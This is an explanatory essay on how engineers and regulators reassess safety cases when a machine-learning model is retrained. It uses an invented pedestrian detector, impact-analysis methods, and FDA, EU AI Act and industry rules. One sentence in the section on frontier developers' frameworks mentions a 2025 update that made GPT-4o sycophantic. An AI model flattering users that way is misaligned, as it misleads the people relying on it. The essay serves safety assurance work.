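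Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give rules for tracing a change through such a tree. If a solution changes, engineers question every goal that relies on it, and then the goals above those. If a context changes, they question the goal it belongs to and everything underneath, because lower goals inherit the context. Under these rules, engineers deliberately mark everything the change could affect. They then decide which marked items it does affect and record a reason for leaving each of the others alone.

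Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a nuclear reactor's trip system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. A flaw discovered in the analysis tool then invalidates the analysis, but the tests still support the claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a crumple zone, because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the claims above.

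Two kinds of evidence give less protection against retraining, because two different tests of the old detector both go out of date when the company replaces that detector. The second test helps only if it doesn't depend on the weights. A margin still helps if the company measures how much of it is left.

The tree also doesn't show when one piece of evidence depends on another. Suppose the company once simulated braking distances using the old detector's miss rate. The simulation may support a claim in a distant branch, and nothing in the diagram connects it to the night test. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes giving each piece of evidence an input manifest, a list of everything that went into it, with version numbers. If the simulation's manifest lists version 1 of the detector and the current version is 2, software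 can flag the simulation. If the inputs have manifests too, the software can also follow indirect links. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tried this, but programmers' build tools have long used much the same check to decide which files to recompile.

### What software can work out

A version number shows that evidence is old but not whether the claim still holds. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* goes further. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) attaches semantic tags, machine-readable labels for what a claim is about, to the argument, and turns each piece of evidence into a metric or a logical formula. For the detector, one formula could be

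recall(current model, night test images) ≥ 0.95

Engineers can then query the tree, for example for everything tagged "night", to find which evidence a change has invalidated. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency braking system.

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that traces how a change in the inputs a component will receive affects data sets and performance requirements, then recommends responses for engineers to consider. The paper demonstrates the tool on a pedestrian detector. Because it focuses on arguments that the development data are sufficient, the approach is better suited to showing that a data set needs more examples of wheelchair users than to showing that retraining has reduced recall at night.

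The most precise rules come from Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. Their method gives each part of the case one of three marks:

- "reuse" if it still holds
- "revise" if it no longer holds
- "recheck" if nobody can tell yet

Evidence about a changed component is marked "recheck" unless an analysis can determine whether the evidence still holds. Repeating a check that takes little effort counts as an analysis. Each goal then takes the worst mark among its subgoals and the strategy that connects them, with "revise" as the worst and "recheck" next. Murphy and colleagues prove that if the top goal is marked "reuse", the updated argument still supports it.

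The strategy needs its own mark because a change can leave every old subgoal true and still invalidate the argument. In one of their examples, a case covers each of a system's three alarms separately, and the developers add a fourth. The three old claims may all hold, but the strategy is marked "revise" because the case doesn't cover the new alarm. The same would happen if a company had argued separately about adults and children and then extended its detector to wheelchair users.

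The proof applies only to claims written as formal statements about models of a system. "The labels are accurate" is not such a statement, so a person has to judge it. The rule for combining marks is still useful, because it prevents a team from reporting that a case holds overall while one of its necessary parts is unresolved.

### Sorting claims by what they depend on

Before investigating the detector's behaviour, the company can sort its claims by what their evidence depends on.

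| Evidence depends on | Example | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data or an unchanged process | Trained staff labelled the 100,000 old images accurately | Keep it, after confirming that the images and labels are the same |
| Architecture and hardware | The detector decides within 50 milliseconds | Keep it, if the network design, software and computer are the same and the test covered the slowest case |
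| Trained weights | Night recall is at least 95% | Reopen the claim |

Only claims in the last row need methods for tracing behaviour, such as regression tests, model diffing and data attribution. For the others, the company can compare checksums of its data, software and settings. A claim that depends on both the hardware and the weights belongs in the last row.

The company has to reassess some claims about data that may seem unaffected by the change. "The training set has a suitable balance of day and night scenes" is about the whole set, and 4,000 added images change the balance. "No verification image is in the training data" could also become false. The company can check both claims by examining the images, without running the detector.

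### Arguments that retraining disturbs less

A company can build its argument so that later changes require less work. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a template for perception components in which the task, not the particular detector, determines the claims. After retraining, engineers have to recheck only the claims about how often the detector makes a given error in a single frame. Software can recalculate the limits in the claims above these.

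Their case study concerns a laser-scanner detector that has to notice a stopped car ahead. A tracker remembers the car until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row, and losing sight of it for five more frames can be enough for a crash. A dangerous approach therefore needs at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance of this is

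P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

| Scene | Test frames | Missed (%) | Upper limit for p (%) | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 1 in 485 |

The limit, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector missed slightly fewer frames in crowded scenes, but those scenes account for nearly 90% of the limit because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty. This shows an engineer which test images to collect next.

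Retraining affects few claims in this design, but it can change the top claim substantially. If the upper limit for uncrowded scenes rose from 6.7% to 8%, the formula would give about 1 in 12,000 for those scenes, a sevenfold increase.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. As Salay and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the formula can greatly underestimate the danger. Retraining may change which cars the detector consistently misses. Whether the assumption holds therefore also depends on the weights, and the company should recheck it by looking for long runs of misses in the new detector's output.

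### Keeping a separate account for each situation

A claim about average recall can hold while the detector fails badly in one kind of scene. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. If the detector has found r people and missed s in a situation, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

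uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected recall = belief + uncertainty / 2

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected recall is 0.5. The uncertainty shrinks as cases accumulate. When it is unclear which situation the system is in, it divides each new case between the possibilities, for example 0.8 to one and 0.2 to another.

The researchers applied this to a detector trained on 70,000 driving images. These are some of the results for people:

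| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure doesn't show the problem in fog. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, and they may come from only a handful of images, but the result is a good reason to test the detector properly in fog or keep the car out of it. When the company updates the detector, it could compare the old and new versions in each situation and reassess a narrower claim, such as recall on rainy nights.

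The method becomes impractical with many conditions. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, so 2,000 night pedestrians would average about two per situation. Herd and colleagues point out that the method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence.

That last limitation matters most after retraining. Suppose the company added the new detector's night results to the old one's. It would have 1,922 + 1,912 = 3,834 pedestrians found out of 4,000, or 95.85%, which is neither detector's actual rate. The larger combined sample would also make the night claim look well supported, although the new detector's results alone don't support it. The company should therefore restart the counts from zero for every claim that depends on the weights.

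*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a related method that updates confidence in claims while the system is in use. It tracks indicators attached to the claims, such as the share of nearby traffic cones that a detector misses. Confidence in a claim rises gradually while its indicator stays within a set limit and falls at once when it doesn't. This can reveal a wrong decision not to reassess a claim, but only after the new model is in use.

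### The objection that safety can't be assessed in parts

All of these methods assume that engineers can reassess part of a case and keep the rest. In *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?*, Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues argue that the way engineers usually do this is unsound, for two reasons.

One reason is that new information can undermine a safety argument, and that information may come from another part of the same case. Valid mathematical proofs, by contrast, remain valid when combined. Suppose one claim is that an occasional missed frame is harmless because the tracker remembers each pedestrian, and another is that false alarms are rare because the car ignores anything not detected in three consecutive frames. If the detector finds someone in a dark coat in only two of every three frames, the car never starts tracking that person, so the missed frames are not harmless.

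The other reason is that safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, so a small change in one part can create a danger elsewhere. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because of an ignition switch with a new part that provided too little resistance. The key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and in some cases disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. Cassano and colleagues think the airbag software was probably designed on the assumption that a car in accessory mode is parked, and an airbag that goes off in a parked car could injure someone getting in. Engineers who checked only the switch would not have found the problem with the airbags.

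Small changes can also add up. Johnson & Johnson's DePuy division introduced an all-metal hip implant in 2005, and American regulators cleared it without clinical trials because it resembled an older implant of metal and plastic. The new implant's ancestry went back through 95 devices over more than five decades. It shed metal particles into patients' blood and tissue.

Cassano and colleagues want an explicit safety case through which engineers can trace a change's effects on the whole system. They consider it impractical to start again after every change where designs change often. Two of these researchers, Mark Lawford and Tom Maibaum, later worked with Kokaly, Salay and colleagues on an algorithm for tracing these effects, described in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (2017). The algorithm traces a change through the car's design and then through the safety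 argument, and the researchers have shown that it misses no affected item.

The algorithm does create some unnecessary work. When the researchers removed a backup switch from the design of a powered sliding door, the algorithm marked eight items for revision and four for rechecking. They counted two units of work for each item to revise, two more for each design term to check in a revised claim, and one for each recheck, for a total of 48. Linking the design to individual terms in the claims instead of to whole claims cut this to 28, because only one term in each revised claim then needed checking.

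The guarantee holds only if the links are complete and another tool correctly traces effects within the design. If nobody had linked the ignition switch to the airbag software, the algorithm could have missed the danger too. Kokaly and colleagues also can't yet identify new claims that an added component requires. Their reply answers the objection that reusing parts of a case is unsound in principle, but it doesn't protect a company whose original argument left something out.

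When a neural network is retrained, a tracing tool that misses nothing has to mark every claim that depends on the weights. The company also needs a check that doesn't rely on the argument's links, such as replaying recorded drives through the car's complete software, including the tracker and the braking decisions. To catch changes that add up, it should compare each new detector with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Three updates that each lowered night recall by 0.3 points would probably each go unnoticed in a test on 2,000 pedestrians.

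### Reopening by default

The safest rule is to reopen a claim unless somebody can justify leaving it closed. For a retrained model, it could work like this:

1. List everything that changed, including data, code, settings, weights and hardware.
2. Reopen every claim whose evidence depends on a changed item, directly or indirectly, and every claim whose evidence has no record of its inputs.
3. Rerun the stored tests on the new model. Close a claim if the result meets the requirement with an allowance for sampling error.
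4. Where new evidence would be expensive, keep the old evidence only if someone can show that the change can't have made the result worse. Otherwise, collect it again.
5. Give each higher claim the worst mark among the parts it needs.

The distinction between steps 3 and 4 prevents most arguments about which claims to reopen. Rerunning a stored test takes so little work that there is no point debating whether the night test is necessary. Collecting and labelling new night scenes, or driving at dummies on a test track, can take weeks. It is worth looking for a reason not to repeat the work only in those cases.

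Suppose the company has measured stopping distances on a track at night. It could run the new detector on the camera footage recorded up to the point where the car began to brake. If the new detector finds the dummy at least as early in every run, and the rest of the car is unchanged, the car should stop at least as soon, so the old distances are still valid as upper limits. If it finds the dummy later in any run, the company has to repeat the track measurements.

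Proof that an isolated component hasn't changed, or a certificate that covers the new weights, could also justify keeping expensive evidence. A model diff that finds no changes isn't enough, because diffs miss too much. A forecast from reading the data isn't enough either, nor is an attribution that traces a fault to images unrelated to the claim. Such findings can be a reason to add a claim or a test to the reassessment list, but not to remove one.

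Kelly and McDermid recommend noting decisions of "no impact" on the argument itself, so that later readers can see why a part stayed the same. For each claim left closed, the company's record should contain:

- the claim, its evidence, and the versions or checksums of everything the evidence depends on
- the reason the change can't have affected it, with any test or proof that supports the reason
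- the name of the person who decided, and of someone independent who agreed
- the changes that would reopen the claim
- the date and model version of the last full assessment

If the company relies on a test to keep a claim closed, the record should state how large a change the test could have missed, because finding no difference is not a sufficient reason by itself.

### The decision on the invented detector

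The company can now decide about the detector that it retrained with 4,000 wheelchair images. It reruns its stored tests, and it tests wheelchair recall on 1,000 wheelchair users who appear in none of the training images. For each recall claim it calculates a one-sided 95% limit, because it needs protection only against recall being too low. With a measured recall of p among n pedestrians, the limit is approximately

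lower limit = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At night, this is 0.956 − 1.645 × √(0.956 × 0.044 / 2,000) ≈ 0.948. For false alarms, the company uses the corresponding upper limit for a count of random events. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | New evidence | 95% limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime recall at least 97% | 9,802 of 10,000 (98.0%) | At least 97.8% | Holds |
| Night recall at least 95% | 1,912 of 2,000 (95.6%) | At least 94.8% | Reopened |
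| Wheelchair-user recall at least 95% | 962 of 1,000 (96.2%) | At least 95.2% | Passes |
| At most one false alarm an hour | 71 in 100 replayed hours | At most 0.87 an hour | Holds |
| Decision within 50 milliseconds | None needed | – | Old evidence kept |
| Accurate labels | Check of the 4,000 new images | – | Open for one city |

The night result is above 95%, but 2,000 pedestrians aren't enough to show that the detector's true recall is also above 95%. The old detector's lower limit was 95.4% by the same formula, which supported the claim. The new detector's true recall may still be above 95%, but the company can no longer demonstrate it.

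Wheelchair recall passes narrowly. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit just above 95.0%, and one more missed wheelchair user would have put it below that. (The exact limit for the old detector at night is 95.3%.) The company should choose its formula before it sees the results, because a choice made afterwards could decide whether a claim passes. Each limit also has a 5% chance of being too high, so with four such claims the chance of at least one being too high could approach 20%.

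The company keeps the timing evidence because the network design, the software and the car's computer are the same. That is justified only if the number of candidate boxes can't slow the detector beyond what the company measured. This condition would be met if the software caps that number and the original test ran at the cap. The record should include the cap, and that the test ran at it, because an engineer who later raised the cap would have to repeat the test.

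Only the new labels need to be checked. The annotators in one city overlooked dimly lit pedestrians, so the labelling claim remains unresolved for that city's 500 images.

While the night and labelling claims are open, the overall safety claim is open too, and the old detector stays in the cars. The company could try to close the night claim by testing the new detector on more night scenes. If the detector's true recall is 95.6%, the company would need nearly 8,000 night pedestrians for an 80% chance that the lower limit on recall is above 95%. Testing that many would be expensive and would leave the faulty labels in place.

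Correcting the 500 images and retraining is the better choice. This will produce another model, so the company has to rerun the tests of day, night and wheelchair recall and of false alarms. It can keep the timing evidence and the label checks on the other 103,500 images. If night recall rises to 96.0%, as it did on average when the company left those images out, the lower limit on 2,000 pedestrians will be about 95.3% and the claim will pass. The company should test on night images that played no part in the earlier decision, or at least record how many detectors it has tried on the old ones. If it keeps retraining and testing on the same images, a detector that isn't good enough will eventually pass by luck.

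## What regulators require when a model is retrained

The company decides which claims to reopen, but in some industries an authority may also have to approve a retrained model before anyone can use it. The US medical-device regulator gives unusually detailed advice on retraining. Other rules mostly specify when a change needs a new assessment, and the developer has to work out whether a retrained model meets that condition.

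### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A manufacturer must generally submit a device for review again if it changes the device's intended use or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily have such an effect, so a manufacturer that retrains often could spend much of its time waiting for decisions.

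A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the plan without another submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes the same three parts of a plan as the December 2024 version, which explains them as follows.

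The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. One acceptable change is retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type and range of input signal. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

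The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against acceptance criteria set in advance, and release the update. Developers must not have access to the test data, and a manufacturer that plans to reuse those data should explain how it will avoid biased results. These measures address the risk that a company retrains and retests a model until it passes by luck.

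The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The manufacturer writes it before retraining, so it contains predictions that later tests have to check, as in transfer assurance.

The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. But if a device is changed in breach of an authorised plan, it is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and selling it across state lines is illegal.

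### What the plan has to test

The FDA asks the manufacturer to test the intended improvement and also to check specifications that "are not part of the modification, but may be impacted". Where applicable, it also asks for plans to test the entire device after each change and after all the changes together.

The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer retrains software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The retraining is meant to reduce false alarms, while sensitivity (recall) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

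A manufacturer may propose to repeat only a subset of the original tests, but it has to describe and justify the difference. The FDA also suggests that a manufacturer retraining only part of its software explain how it will ensure that the other parts are unaffected. A manufacturer therefore has some room to argue that a test is unnecessary, but it has to do so in the plan, before the retrained model exists, and the guidance doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

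If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. Data attribution could help with this analysis if retraining confirmed the suspected cause.

Suppose the invented pedestrian detector were a medical device with a plan of this kind, and the plan required a lower limit of at least 95% for night recall. The retrained detector's limit is 94.8%, so the company couldn't release it, even though wheelchair recall, the purpose of the update, passed. The company probably couldn't just rerun the test either, because the missing labels in one city are a fault in data management, which is part of the plan.

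### A device cleared for retraining

Contour ProtégéAI+, from MIM Software, outlines organs on CT and MR scans to help clinicians plan radiotherapy. Clinicians review the outlines and can edit them. An FDA record shows no authorised change control plan for the version cleared in February 2025. The next version, cleared on 27 March 2026, has one, which the FDA reviewed together with the device.

The public summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI+*, lists five kinds of planned change, including "Re-training models due to improvements in training data", retraining on an already cleared network design, and adding new models for CT or MR scans. GE HealthCare (2026), which announced the clearance, presents the plan mainly as a way to cover more body parts and scan types.

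MIM tested the new version on 189 images from seven institutions. One measure was the Dice coefficient, which compares two outlines:

Dice = 2 × area or volume of overlap / (size of first outline + size of second outline)

The overlap score is 1 when the outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The results were 0.97 ± 0.01 for the brain and 0.91 ± 0.12 for the bladder. The new outlines had to be non-inferior to those from an older MIM product, meaning no more than a set amount worse. They also had to receive user ratings of at least 3 out of 5.

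MIM broke the results down by age, sex, scanner manufacturer and use of contrast dye. The new male-pelvis model did worse on women, and the summary rules out using it for them. The bladder scores varied far more than the brain scores, so a retrained model could keep the same average score and still draw a few very poor outlines.

The male-pelvis model used a new arrangement of several small networks. MIM tested it with the same procedures and acceptance criteria as the previous version, rather than arguing that the old results still applied to the new design. Repeating the tests is also the cautious approach for a retrained model.

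US guidance is still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An international group of device regulators has also issued guidance on change control plans for software. It aims to bring national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

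### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some AI systems as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. Adding wheelchair images to improve a pedestrian detector wouldn't alter its purpose, so it would count only if it affected compliance.

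If "affect" covers any effect on a property that the requirements concern, nearly every unplanned retraining is a substantial modification. The word could instead cover only changes that might stop the system from complying. Many retrainings would then not be substantial modifications, but the provider would have to test the new model to find out. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

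The Act's preamble, as DATUREX reproduces it, makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to their algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the preamble describes systems that adapt automatically, which doesn't clearly include a model that a company retrains in-house and then sends out as an update. The company may have a better argument under the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

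None of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

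The same regulation clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. This uncertainty gives providers some reason to put off retraining an old system, even when new data would correct a known fault.

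Most of these rules would not apply to the hypothetical detector. The Act leaves the safety of cars and aircraft mainly to the laws for those industries, and only a few of its articles apply directly to those vehicles.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper deals with models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service, so retraining one changes the approved design. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules.

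Under aviation law, the manufacturer classifies a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness and as major otherwise. This works well for a new seat cover, but a manufacturer that retrains a network has to find out how that affects airworthiness before it can classify the change.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, is a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It covers the management of data sets, assurance arguments and measures during operation. It supplements ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, which uses an impact analysis to decide what work engineers must repeat after a change. For a retrained network, they must recheck every claim that depends on the weights.

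UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case that stays valid as the vehicle changes. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. A developer could therefore argue that old evidence still supports a claim after retraining, and an assessor would have to decide whether to accept that argument. AMLAS is stricter on this point because teams following it must repeat its deployment stage for every update.

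### What prompts frontier developers to test again

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have written their own safety frameworks, which concern severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Their triggers for a new evaluation have mostly been computing, time or capability:

- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing (a measure that also counts better methods), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
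- Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective computing and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, and significant changes in deployment that make an earlier report on a model's capabilities no longer applicable.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their documents. None of these three versions treats a change in the training data alone as a trigger. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, so triggers like these would be poor at catching a similar problem.

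EU guidelines also set a threshold based on computing. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Computing is easy to measure, but a small fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the guidelines and the accompanying Code of Practice good first steps that leave uncertainties.

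Under the voluntary Code, a developer can forgo outside evaluators for a given risk if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To show this, the developer must still run benchmarks on the new model, which are a lighter test than the outside evaluation they replace.

### Evidence of no effect in place of a new test

None of these rules and frameworks routinely allows evidence that a behaviour is unaffected to replace testing of the retrained model. Some leave room for that argument but don't define what would prove it.

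| Rules | What prompts a fresh assessment | Room to argue that a test is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Each planned change | A justified subset of tests, agreed in advance |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | None stated, and guidelines are unfinished |
| EU aviation rules | A change to the approved design | Less scrutiny if the change is minor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | A change that an impact analysis finds relevant | Possible for parts shown to be unaffected |
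| UL 4600 | A change that affects the safety case | Possible if the assessor accepts the argument |
| Frontier developers' frameworks | Mainly computing, time or capability | No general rule for retrained models |

A company that reopens claims by default and reruns its stored tests will therefore have most of what an authority is likely to ask for. If it wants to keep the results of expensive tests, such as the night-time braking trials, it should agree beforehand with the authority or assessor on what evidence would justify keeping them. None of these schemes formally recognises a model diff or an influence score, so the company would have to plant faults of its own and use them to show how often the method misses a real change.
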